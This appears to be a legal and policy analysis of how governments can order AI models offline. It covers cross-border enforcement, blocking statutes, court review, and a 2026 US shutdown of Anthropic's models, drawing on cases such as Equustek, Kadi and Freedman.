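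Bessent was more precise about one part of the understanding, saying the presidents agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Each government would apply that principle to its own forces, and Bessent mentioned no inspectors.

At the UN on 22 September, 20 countries including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey issued a joint statement. They asked member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The power to convene states is much weaker than the power to issue them binding orders. The same day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to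 control AI.

The General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue in August 2025. The panel summarises research without prescribing policy, and the Dialogue lets governments compare their approaches. The Security Council, which could issue binding orders, was due to be briefed by the researcher Yoshua Bengio and AI companies on 23 September, but a briefing creates no obligations.

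Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a technology stability board. The country's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that the board would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. On 3 December, Solomon said the board was needed more urgently, but Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that he would not confirm whether it would be set up.

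Its model is the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. The board's charter expressly creates no legal rights or obligations, but governments often follow its recommendations because investors and other regulators notice if they don't. An AI version could become an authoritative fact-finder, while national authorities kept the power to issue orders.

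The European Union is also seeking a global agreement through the UN and the G7 and G20 groups of large economies. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Brussels hopes Washington will be more receptive now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss AI governance with Congress but expects it to take time. Congress could fund American participation in a testing body or pass a domestic shutdown law, but it cannot negotiate a treaty without the President. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

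## Whether an order binds anyone outside the issuing state

No international body can yet order a model offline, so a government that wants to stop one abroad has to act alone or persuade other states to help. Supporters of unilateral orders point to June 2026, when Anthropic cut off users in every country within hours of receiving a letter from the US government. Opponents reply that the letter bound only Anthropic, and that a foreign company running its own copy of a model could have ignored it. Both are right about June, so they disagree over how often a government will be able to bind a company that controls access to a model worldwide.

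### Why courts refuse to enforce foreign regulators' orders

If the US Commerce Department fined a Finnish data centre for running a restricted model and sued in Helsinki to collect, it would almost certainly lose before the court considered any question about AI. Courts often apply foreign law to private disputes, such as a London case over a French contract. But they generally refuse to enforce another state's taxes, penalties and regulatory commands, because doing so would help a foreign government exercise its sovereign power on their territory. Judges also don't want to choose which foreign governments' policies deserve their help.

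The High Court of Australia applied this rule in 1988 to the British government's attempt to stop the publication of *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of the retired intelligence officer Peter Wright. The government relied on Wright's duty of confidence, which sounds like an ordinary private claim, but the court rejected the claim because its real purpose was to protect the British state's interest in the secrecy of its intelligence service. If the United States sued on national security grounds to stop a foreign company from running a model, its claim would be much the same.

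Treaties don't make such orders enforceable abroad. The EU's Brussels Ia Regulation makes civil judgments from one member state enforceable in the others, and the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention does something similar among a wider group of countries. Both exclude "revenue, customs or administrative matters". The Hague Convention also excludes interim measures, so it wouldn't cover even a court's emergency suspension of a model.

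Whether the exclusion applies depends on the kind of power a regulator uses. In *Movic* (2020), Belgian authorities asked a Belgian court to stop Dutch companies from reselling event tickets unlawfully. The EU's Court of Justice treated most of the case as a civil matter, because the authorities were using a procedure that was also open to consumer groups. It made an exception for their request that officials be able to establish future violations by sworn report, since no private claimant could do that. An AI regulator that asked a court for an ordinary injunction might therefore get a judgment that other member states would enforce, but they would not enforce an administrative order that the regulator issued itself.

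Courts can still take account of a foreign order that they won't enforce. If a French hospital sued Anthropic over the June outage, the judge could consider whether American law had made it illegal to perform the contract. EU contract law lets a court give effect to such a prohibition if it comes from the country where the company had to perform the contract. Anthropic would argue that it performs the contract on its American servers, and the hospital would argue that Anthropic has to deliver the service in France.

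### Worldwide orders to online companies

Courts have been more willing to issue their own worldwide orders to companies that do business in their country. In the leading example, Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a distributor called Datalink of relabelling its products and stealing its trade secrets. Datalink ignored several court orders, left the province and kept selling through its websites. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from its Canadian search results, but Datalink moved the material to new pages. A British Columbia court then ordered Google, which nobody had accused of wrongdoing, to remove the websites from its results worldwide.

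In *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that a court may restrain conduct anywhere in the world when this is necessary to make an injunction effective. Buyers abroad could still have found Datalink if the order had covered only Canada, and Google did not claim that compliance would cost it much. Google objected that the order might conflict with another country's laws. The majority called this theoretical and told Google to come back if it had evidence. The two dissenting judges agreed that the court had the power to make the order but thought it should not have done so, partly because the supposedly temporary order had in effect ended the case.

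Google went instead to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Equustek did not respond. According to IR Global's *Google v. Equustek; Jurisdiction over the global internet*, Equustek had never intended to ask American courts to enforce the order. In *Google LLC v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), Judge Edward Davila issued an injunction blocking enforcement in the United States. He relied on Section 230, the American law that protects online services from liability for other people's content, and did not decide Google's arguments about free speech and respect for foreign courts. He made the injunction permanent that December, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *Google Inc.’s Fight Against a Worldwide Injunction*.

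Google took this American ruling back to British Columbia, but in *Equustek Solutions Inc. v. Jack* (2018), Justice Smith of the province's Supreme Court refused to change the order. Gowling WLG's *Equustek again* quotes his explanation that the American ruling only prevented enforcement in American courts and didn't stop his own court from giving orders to companies under its jurisdiction. He also saw no sign that the Canadian order required Google to break American law, since no American law obliged Google to list Datalink.

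Google had complied with the Canadian order before it sued in California. It had a business in Canada, so the Canadian court did not need American help to enforce the order. An AI developer in Google's position might find it harder to win in California, because Section 230 covers content that somebody else provides, and a model's answers are arguably the developer's own.

European courts have been more cautious. France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €100,000 in 2016 because it removed certain search results about people only from its European sites and for users in Europe, rather than worldwide. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice held that EU law did not require worldwide removal. It reasoned that many countries don't recognise a right to have such results removed, or balance it differently against the public's right to information, and that nothing in the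 legislation suggested EU lawmakers had meant to set that balance for countries outside the EU. But the Court left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved. France's highest administrative court still ruled against the CNIL in 2020, because French law gave it no power to make such an order.

In *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, decided nine days after *Google v CNIL*, an Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove a post that insulted her, along with identical and equivalent posts. The Court of Justice held that the EU's directive on electronic commerce did not prevent an Austrian judge from ordering their removal worldwide, as long as the order respected international law. The Court did not explain what international law required, so national courts have to work that out.

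In Australia, the online safety regulator tried and failed to have material removed worldwide. In April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, ordered X to remove 65 posts containing video of the attack. X hid them from users in Australia, but the Commissioner argued that this was not enough because Australians could disguise their location with a virtual private network. Justice Kennett of the Federal Court refused to extend a temporary injunction against X. The statute required a company to take "all reasonable steps" to remove material, and he did not think Parliament had meant this to include removal everywhere, because an Australian official would then be deciding what people in every other country could watch. He also expected foreign courts to refuse to enforce such an order. The Commissioner dropped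 the case the month after he ruled.

None of these courts denied that a state can command a company that does business on its territory. They disagreed about whether a particular statute went that far and whether the harm justified interfering abroad. Shutting down a model interferes far more than removing a few websites, since it stops millions of lawful uses along with the dangerous ones. But there is often a better reason to make a shutdown worldwide. Blocking a violent video in Australia keeps most Australians from seeing it, while blocking a hacking model there does not protect an Australian hospital from hackers in another country.

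### Compliance through the addressee

The Commerce Department did not need a foreign court in June because Anthropic's staff and servers were under US jurisdiction. Alliancy's *Le kill switch sur Fable 5 et Mythos 5 replace la géopolitique* (2026) notes that Anthropic's cutoff also disabled both models on partner platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, which companies use to build their own products. A bank in Lyon could therefore lose the service even if no one in France had received an order.

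The bank had no duty to obey Commerce, and it broke no law by trying to log in. But a French judge could not have helped it much, because the judge had no authority over Commerce and no way to restart a server in the United States. France's advisory council on AI warned that keeping the computers in France would not necessarily help, according to Clubic's *Scandalisé par les restrictions des modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5*. If the developer still controls the software on a French server, it can switch it off from California.

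A unilateral order is enough in practice to restrict a closed model whose developer obeys its home government, even though the order legally binds almost nobody abroad.

### Blocking statutes and contradictory orders

A government can forbid companies on its territory to comply with another state's order. The EU's blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, does this for a list of American laws, mostly sanctions on Cuba and Iran. European companies may not obey the listed laws without the Commission's permission, and courts in the EU may not enforce foreign judgments based on them. A company can sue anyone who causes it a loss by applying those laws.

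*Bank Melli Iran* (2021) shows the difficulty this creates for companies. Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States, cancelled an Iranian bank's phone and internet contracts after the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018. The Court of Justice held that the blocking statute applied even though no American official had given the company an order. If the evidence suggested that Telekom Deutschland had cancelled because of the sanctions, it had to prove another reason. But a court also had to consider whether forcing the company to keep the customer would harm it disproportionately.

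The EU list does not include the Export Control Reform Act, on which Commerce relied in June. Adding it would not have brought Fable back, because the EU statute binds European companies and Anthropic's parent company is American. Adding it could matter more for the November rule on data centres. If the Act were listed, a Finnish operator that turned away a customer from Shanghai because of the rule could be breaking EU law, while one that accepted the customer could lose its supply of American chips.

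China's laws are broader. Under rules its commerce ministry issued in 2021, a Chinese company must report a foreign measure that improperly stops it from doing normal business with a third country. The ministry can then forbid compliance, and a company harmed by someone else's compliance can sue for damages in China. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed the same year, prohibits anyone from helping carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations. When BIS warned companies in May 2025 about using Huawei's Ascend chips, the ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the American position might be breaking that law.

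European governments have defied American export controls before. In 1982 President Reagan barred the foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. A Dutch subsidiary, Sensor Nederland, refused to deliver equipment to a French buyer, but a court in The Hague ordered it to do so. The court found no basis in international law for applying the American rule to a Dutch company. France ordered another subsidiary, Dresser France, to ship its compressors. When Dresser France complied, the US Commerce Department cut it off from American goods and technology. Reagan lifted the measures that November after months of protest from his allies.

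Sensor and Dresser could not obey one country's law without breaking another's. A company told to stop running a model will rarely face that conflict, because another government's permission to run the model doesn't oblige the company to run it. The US Supreme Court took this approach in *Hartford Fire* (1993), when London insurers complained that American competition law punished conduct that British law allowed. It found no real conflict, because the insurers could obey both countries' laws by avoiding that conduct. Justice Smith reasoned in much the same way about Google.

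This favours whoever gives the strictest order. A company faces a true contradiction if another state requires it to continue the service, for example because that state's hospitals depend on it, or if a blocking statute forbids the company to comply. Demands over the weights could also conflict. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act and the Secretary of Homeland Security issued an order under it, the developer would have to preserve the weights, while a foreign regulator might want them deleted.

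A company caught between such orders has few good options. It can ask one government for an exemption, or divide its service so that each state's orders apply to separate staff and servers. It can also follow Google's example and ask its home courts to declare the foreign order unenforceable, as Langlois' *Unenforceability in the U.S. a Non-Starter* suggests, but that protects only its assets at home. A blocking statute does not automatically excuse a company abroad either. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a French law against handing over documents did not stop American judges from ordering French companies to produce them. Most companies will probably obey whichever government can hurt them more.

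### Choosing between competing authorities

*Comity* is the traditional way to avoid such conflicts. A court or agency considers the other state's interests and may hold back, although it usually has no legal duty to do so. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 sets out a comity procedure for data requests. A provider has 14 days to object to an American demand for a foreign customer's communications if obeying it would risk breaking the law of a country that has a data agreement with the United States. The judge then weighs, among other things, both governments' interests, the penalties the provider would face abroad and the customer's links to the United States.

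A similar rule for AI would make the issuing authority record who depends on the model abroad, which would improve on what happened in June. But the judge would still sit in the issuing state's courts, and few judges would put a foreign clinic's needs above their own government's warning of an attack.

*Notice and consultation* let the other government state its own position. Under a 1991 agreement, American and European competition authorities notify each other when a case may affect the other side's important interests. Each can also ask the other to act against conduct in the other's territory. On 12 June, Commerce could have phoned the French and Canadian governments during the hours officials spent trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable.

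Consultation between regulators does not determine whose decision prevails. In 2001 the US Justice Department approved General Electric's purchase of Honeywell subject to conditions. The European Commission then prohibited it, although both companies were American and the two authorities had been in close contact. The merger collapsed because it could not go ahead without the Commission's approval. An AI developer, by contrast, could usually restrict its service by country, so one regulator's ban need not stop the service elsewhere.

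Having a *lead authority* settles whether an order binds anyone outside the issuing state. Under the GDPR, the data-protection authority in the country of a company's main European office leads cross-border cases. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects their objections, a board of all the national authorities makes a binding decision, normally by a two-thirds majority. In 2023 Ireland's authority wanted to order Meta to suspend transfers of European users' data to the United States without fining it. Other authorities objected, the board sided with them, and Ireland had to impose a fine, which came to €1.2 billion.

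The board makes this system acceptable to countries that don't host the large companies. An AI system that copied the lead authority without the board would give nearly every important case to the United States or China, where the leading developers are, and so formalise the arrangement that other governments complained about in June. The Meta case took about ten months from Ireland's draft to its final decision, so an emergency procedure would have to let the lead authority act first and put objections to the board afterwards.

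### How other governments took the June 2026 shutdown

The order came three days before the G7 summit in Evian, where leaders of seven wealthy democracies were due to discuss AI. At a lunch attended by President Trump, President Macron warned that the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", according to National Law Review. He said this would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them. Newsday (2026) reports that he was glad American officials recognised the danger of advanced models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He wanted the democracies' security agencies to cooperate, and promised more money for French AI in case they did not.

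Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said before the summit that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation", but that it would be a mistake to accept it and not diversify, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Canada’s Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence* (2026). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued that democracies should have free access to advanced AI to protect their critical infrastructure, according to a Financial Times report cited by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal. A European Commission spokesman told Euronews that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

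These leaders mostly complained that the order was sudden and treated allies like adversaries. They did not dispute that the United States could give orders to an American company, which is consistent with the *Lotus* rule. This suggests they would accept an order in a real emergency if Washington consulted them and applied it evenly.

Macron proposed a network of "trusted partners". Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes talks about giving such partners access to the most advanced models. 24 Kanal adds that friendly governments and companies would keep their access even during future restrictions. This would protect the partners from an order based on nationality, but it would not help if the model had to go offline for everyone. Nine days later, Lutnick drew up his own list of trusted partners and used it to readmit American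 organisations to Mythos.

European researchers disagreed about what to do next. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own models, The Decoder reports. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not match Fable and wanted to secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by trade threats. Europe could carry out Röttger's plan sooner, but an American developer could not honour such a contract if Commerce forbade it, so the promise would have to come from the US government.

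European companies did not rush to leave their American suppliers. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, written during the shutdown, quotes the researcher Francesca Musiani's view that most still put performance and productivity ahead of sovereignty. This supports the argument that the United States can keep acting alone. However, replacing a supplier takes longer than the 19 days Fable was unavailable. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) also reports that some experts think erratic decisions about access are already undermining Washington's efforts to sell American AI abroad.

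### What an order can do once the weights are public

Customers who want a model that the US government can't switch off can download a Chinese one. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. OpenRouter is only one service, and low prices explain much of that share.

Nobody can recall published weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that users can also remove a model's built-in safeguards by training it further. An order can still restrict several of the people and companies involved with the copies.

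| Addressee | What an order can achieve | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Stops its own online service, new downloads from its site and later versions | Every copy already downloaded |
| Websites that host the files | Removes the files and known variants | Sites in other countries and direct sharing between users |
| Cloud companies | Stops them from running the model for customers | Cloud companies outside the state's reach |
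| Businesses that use the model | Forbids use, on pain of a fine | Users abroad and private users nobody can find |

Cloud companies are probably the most useful companies to address orders to, because the strongest models need a lot of hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each they fill about a terabyte, and an Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a single working copy needs at least 13 H100s. Users can shrink the numbers to save memory, which lowers quality somewhat, but most people who want to use such a model at full strength will rent it from somebody. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce those risks at the right chokepoints. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments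 should abandon export controls that fail, and that the companies that provide access to models are often the best placed to act.

A well-funded criminal group is harder to stop because it can rent servers in a country that ignores the order, buy its own, or use a smaller model that runs on one machine. Modified versions of a model are also hard to cover. Alibaba's Qwen models are the basis for roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review. Further training changes the numbers in a model's files, so they no longer match the original's digital fingerprint. An order that names one set of files would miss these variants, while an order against everything derived from Qwen would stop thousands of harmless products.

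Stopping later versions of a model is slower but more dependable. The published copies stay as capable as they are, while defenders can use newer models to find and fix the weaknesses those copies can exploit. The approach works only if the developer's government cooperates or the developer needs something from the issuing state. For Moonshot, either Beijing would have to consent or the United States would have to use access to chips as pressure.

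Some American officials have considered going further. Tech Policy Press reports suggestions of export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged copying of American ones. Lawfare mentions talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent saying sanctions are "on the table". More than 230 technology companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. Liability would lead most American cloud providers to drop Chinese models, and sanctions could deter foreign providers that need dollars or American chips from hosting them, but neither would remove copies from servers in China.

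Restricting only American open-weight models could leave the United States with even fewer developers to give orders to. An article in Just Security argues that universities, start-ups and most governments will build on open models whatever Washington does, so they would turn to Chinese ones.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Each state's courts decide under their own law whether an order is binding, so no evidence can show that an order binds everywhere. American and Canadian judges disagreed about an order against Google, and neither court could overrule the other. But evidence could show whether unilateral orders work well enough that a government doesn't need anyone's consent.

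The November rule will provide some evidence once the 90-day period for existing services ends. If most of the foreign data centres affected apply for licences or drop their restricted customers, the United States can control companies abroad by threatening their chip supply. If many switch to Huawei's chips, or their governments tell them to ignore BIS, the United States will need those governments' agreement. A Malaysian or Singaporean court ruling on a contract that an operator cancelled because of the rule would be especially useful, as *Sensor* was in 1982.

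For closed models, the best evidence would be customers' contract renewals over the next few years. European and Canadian companies renew with their AI suppliers regularly, so a lasting move away from American models after June should be visible. Researchers would have to separate the effect of the order from that of cheaper Chinese models, perhaps by comparing companies that used Fable with similar ones that didn't.

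A government could measure how well its first order restricting an open-weight model works. It would count the model's downloads and the cloud services offering it before the order, then again a week and a month later, including variants and foreign sites. If use fell by 90% but attacks using the model continued at the same rate, the order would have mostly stopped people who weren't carrying out the attacks.

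## Whether a judge must authorise the order or only review it

No judge approved the order that made Anthropic switch off Fable and Mythos in June 2026, and none had ruled on it by the time the government lifted it. Most people who want governments to be able to issue such orders also want courts to check them. They disagree about whether a judge should act before or after an order takes effect, and about who should have to start the case.

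### Export orders that courts can barely review

People who sue an American agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). It requires agencies to publish most new rules in draft, and it lets a court cancel a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency ignored evidence or treated similar companies differently without saying why. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts "functions exercised under" it from both parts of the APA. So nobody can use the APA to make the Commerce Department explain to a court why it restricted Fable but not a rival model.

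A company can still bring two kinds of claim. It can argue that an order violated the Constitution, for example by punishing its speech or taking its property without a fair hearing. It can also argue that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, meaning outside its legal powers altogether.

The second argument seldom works. Commerce put a Chinese textile company, Changji Esquel, on its Entity List in 2020 over alleged forced labour, and the company sued. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, agreed that it could hear an *ultra vires* claim despite the exemption. But the company had to show that Commerce had broken a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute, and the court thought the company was unlikely to succeed.

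Under that test, the best-known objection to the June letter may be one of the weaker ones. The objection is that answering a prompt isn't an export, which is a dispute about how to read a definition. The rule that Commerce may not use section 4817 to control "informational materials" looks much more like a specific prohibition. Even so, winning on that point might not have been enough, since Commerce had also cited its military-intelligence regulation.

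Foreign users have even less protection. The US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A bank in Lyon that lost access to Fable would therefore have had trouble bringing the kind of claim that ECRA still allows, even though the order was formally aimed at people like its staff.

One American customer did sue: Legion LegalTech, a San Jose maker of drafting software for lawyers, filed in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order exceeded ECRA, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most American sanctions. Harvard Law Review notes that the company's complaint included the informational-materials argument.

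Legion would have had to overcome the exemption to use the APA. It could have argued that an order ECRA doesn't authorise is not a function exercised "under" ECRA. But every plaintiff says the agency exceeded its powers, so this argument would leave very little of the exemption.

Legion had a better case on *standing*, the rule that a plaintiff must have suffered an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that some of Legion's developers were Canadians working from Canada, whom the order covered directly. The government could have answered that Legion's American staff lost access only because Anthropic chose to cut off everyone. But in the 2019 case about a citizenship question on the US census, the Supreme Court accepted that a plaintiff can sue over the predictable reactions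 of third parties, and Anthropic's reaction was easy to predict. TechSpot reports that Anthropic had already restored Fable with nationality checks when Legion sued, which would have limited the injury to the Canadians, but this seems to be a mistake because the model was offline until 1 July according to other accounts.

Legion dropped the case within days of learning that the government had lifted the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). It might have been able to continue. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man pursue his lawsuit over the no-fly list after the government had taken him off it, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back. Commerce had expressly reserved the right to restore its controls on Anthropic. But Legion had regained access to the model, and few small companies would keep paying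 lawyers to settle a point of principle. So the main questions about the June order remain undecided.

### Orders that take effect first and go to court later

A company can challenge a decision of the European Commission on much broader grounds. It has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision on the grounds that the Commission lacked the power to make it, broke an important procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. The judges leave the Commission some discretion on technical questions, but since *Tetra Laval* (2005) they have had to check that its evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion. The company can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

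EU courts could probably review a Commission order to withdraw a model, even though Article 93 of the AI Act calls it a "request". The courts look at whether a measure has binding legal effects, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

Going to court does not suspend the Commission's decision. To get a suspension, the developer has to apply to the court's president and show an arguable case, a risk of serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment, and a balance of interests in its favour. Financial loss normally doesn't count as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival or would permanently change its market position. A start-up with a single model could therefore get a suspension more easily than Google. The applicant has to prove urgency from its own losses, so the president would consider harm to the hospitals that use the model only when weighing the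 interests on each side.

In 2001 the Commission used an interim measure to make IMS Health, which sells data on medicine sales, license its map of 1,860 German sales zones to competitors. About five weeks later, the president of the EU's Court of First Instance provisionally suspended the measure before hearing the Commission in full. He confirmed the suspension that October because the Commission's argument went beyond earlier case law and the licences could have changed the market permanently. The Commission's new interim powers over AI models would be open to a similar challenge, since their legal basis is also doubtful.

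Amazon was less successful. In September 2023 the president of the General Court suspended its duty to publish a database of the advertisements on its site. Six months later the vice-president of the Court of Justice accepted that Amazon might suffer serious harm, but reversed the suspension because it could have delayed the aims of the EU's Digital Services Act for years.

A court ruling can also come too late to help the company that wins it. In October 2023 the European Commission ordered Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, to undo its purchase of the cancer-test company Grail. Illumina was also under pressure from American regulators, and it spun Grail off in June 2024. That September the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had never had the power to review the deal. The Commission withdrew its decisions and a fine of €432 million, but the companies remained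 separate.

Customers have much weaker rights in Luxembourg than Legion had in Washington. Anyone other than the addressee generally has to show that the decision concerns them directly and individually, meaning it affects them in a way that sets them apart from others. A hospital that had only bought access to a model, like thousands of other customers, would probably fail that test.

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act and California's plan would also let the order take effect before a court reviewed it.

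### Sanctions ordered by the United Nations

EU courts have insisted on later review even when the original order came from the UN Security Council. In October 2001 a Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets without showing him any evidence. The EU's lower court thought it had almost no power to interfere, because states must obey the Council.

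In 2008 the Court of Justice disagreed. It held that it could not review the Security Council's resolution, but that EU judges must fully review the EU regulation implementing it. It found that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to defend himself, to a court and to property. The Court accepted that the EU could not have warned him before freezing his money, since he might have moved it. It also left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

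The Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons and kept him on the list. He sued again, and in 2013 the Court of Justice ruled that the authorities must produce evidence for at least one of their reasons. They may ask to keep some of it secret, but the judges decide whether the secrecy is justified. The Commission had no evidence to give them. By then the UN had removed Kadi from its own list, where he had been for almost 11 years.

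Suppose the Security Council ordered all states to disconnect a model, and an EU regulation required a Finnish data centre to comply. The data centre's owner could ask the EU courts to annul the regulation. If the owner won, Finland would have to disobey either the Council or the EU courts. Under the sensible rule on warnings in *Kadi*, the authorities might be justified in acting without notice, provided they gave reasons soon afterwards, because a developer that knew an order was coming could copy its weights to another country.

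### Regulators that must ask a court first

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine an online service on its own authority, but it needs a court order to cut the service off. The Online Safety Act 2023 provides for two kinds of order, which it calls *business disruption measures*. A *service restriction order* requires other companies, such as payment firms and advertising networks, to stop working with the service. An *access restriction order* requires internet providers or app stores to block it. Ofcom can ask for an access restriction order only if a service restriction order has not prevented significant harm to people in Britain or would not be enough to prevent it.

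For either order, the court must find that the service is still breaching an enforceable duty, and that the order is appropriate for preventing harm and proportionate to the risk. Ofcom will normally have ruled against the service already, but Ofcom can go straight to court if the risk is serious enough. In an urgent case it can seek an interim order, but must show that a breach is likely and that the danger is too great to wait for proof.

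Because the court gives its orders to companies in Britain, it can act against a foreign service that ignores Ofcom. In January 2026 Ofcom began investigating X after people used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real people. Ofcom said the investigation could lead to business disruption measures. But Parliament wrote the Act for social networks, search engines and pornography sites. As passed, it covers a chatbot mainly if people can share content through it or use it to search several websites, so a model that helped hackers in private conversations could fall outside it.

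Ireland's Data Protection Commission did go to court over an AI model. On 6 August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. It relied, for the first time, on a section of the Data Protection Act that lets it seek an order suspending the use of personal data when there is an urgent need to protect people's rights.

Two days later, X promised the court that it would suspend its use of the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. In September it made the promise permanent and the Commission ended the case, so the judge never had to decide whether X had broken the law. X could still train Grok on other data, and it released a new version within a week of its first promise.

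The Irish case against X shows that a court procedure can be fast once it begins. Italy's order against ChatGPT, which needed no judge, had an effect in about a day. Most of the delay in Ireland came before the court was involved, because X had been using the posts for three months when the Data Protection Commission applied. But X had a subsidiary in Dublin and a reason to cooperate. A court could have done much less against a developer like DeepSeek.

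Anthropic's draft bill would put a similar system into American law, with a federal judge deciding whether to stop a model.

### Licensing bodies that must go to court themselves

Another American model comes from film censorship. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore cinema without submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that the film would have got a licence, but its courts convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, because an exhibitor who disagreed with the censors had to start a lawsuit himself and could wait months for a ruling. It required three safeguards:

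- The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film.
- Within a short fixed time, the censor must either grant a licence or go to court. It may hold the film back only for that period and only to preserve the existing situation.
- The court must decide promptly.

The Court put the burden on the censor because a censor's job is to censor, and an exhibitor may give up a film rather than pay for a lawsuit. AI developers and customers face a similar choice, as Legion's case suggests.

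An American judge applied *Freedman* to software in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, which the government treated as a weapon that needed an export licence. The judge held that computer code was speech and that the licensing system lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. An appeals panel agreed in 1999. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) recounts that the appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and no final appellate ruling followed.

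It is uncertain whether model weights are speech too. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they are mainly instructions for machines, whereas people use source code to explain ideas to one another. According to an article in Lawfare, a government restricts weights because of what they can do, not what they express. Another Lawfare article argues that language models consist of human expression and have a good claim to count as "pure speech", which the government could restrict only for the strongest reasons.

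Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should have First Amendment protections from the start, even if courts later decide it doesn't need them. A practical reason to agree is that the whole system could collapse, possibly during an emergency, if Congress left the protections out and a court later ruled that weights were speech.

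The Supreme Court has since limited *Freedman*. In 2002 it held that Chicago did not have to go to court whenever it refused a permit for an event in a park, because the city's rules did not depend on what people said there. The government would argue that a limit on dangerous capabilities does not depend on content either. A developer would reply that it does, because officials can identify a dangerous capability only by reading the model's answers, for instance about viruses.

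*Freedman* fits the publication of new weights better than it fits an order like the one in June. Suppose a developer plans to publish a model on Monday and the government objects. A judge can keep the weights private for two weeks while both sides present evidence, and the developer loses two weeks. If the judge let the developer publish first, a later ruling for the government would be nearly useless. Fable was already running, so the status quo was that people had access. On a strict reading of *Freedman*, the government would have had to persuade a judge before restricting that access.

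### How two courts treated the Pentagon's claims about Anthropic

American courts have already examined security claims about an AI developer in one case, although it concerned government purchasing rather than public use. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused two, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington.

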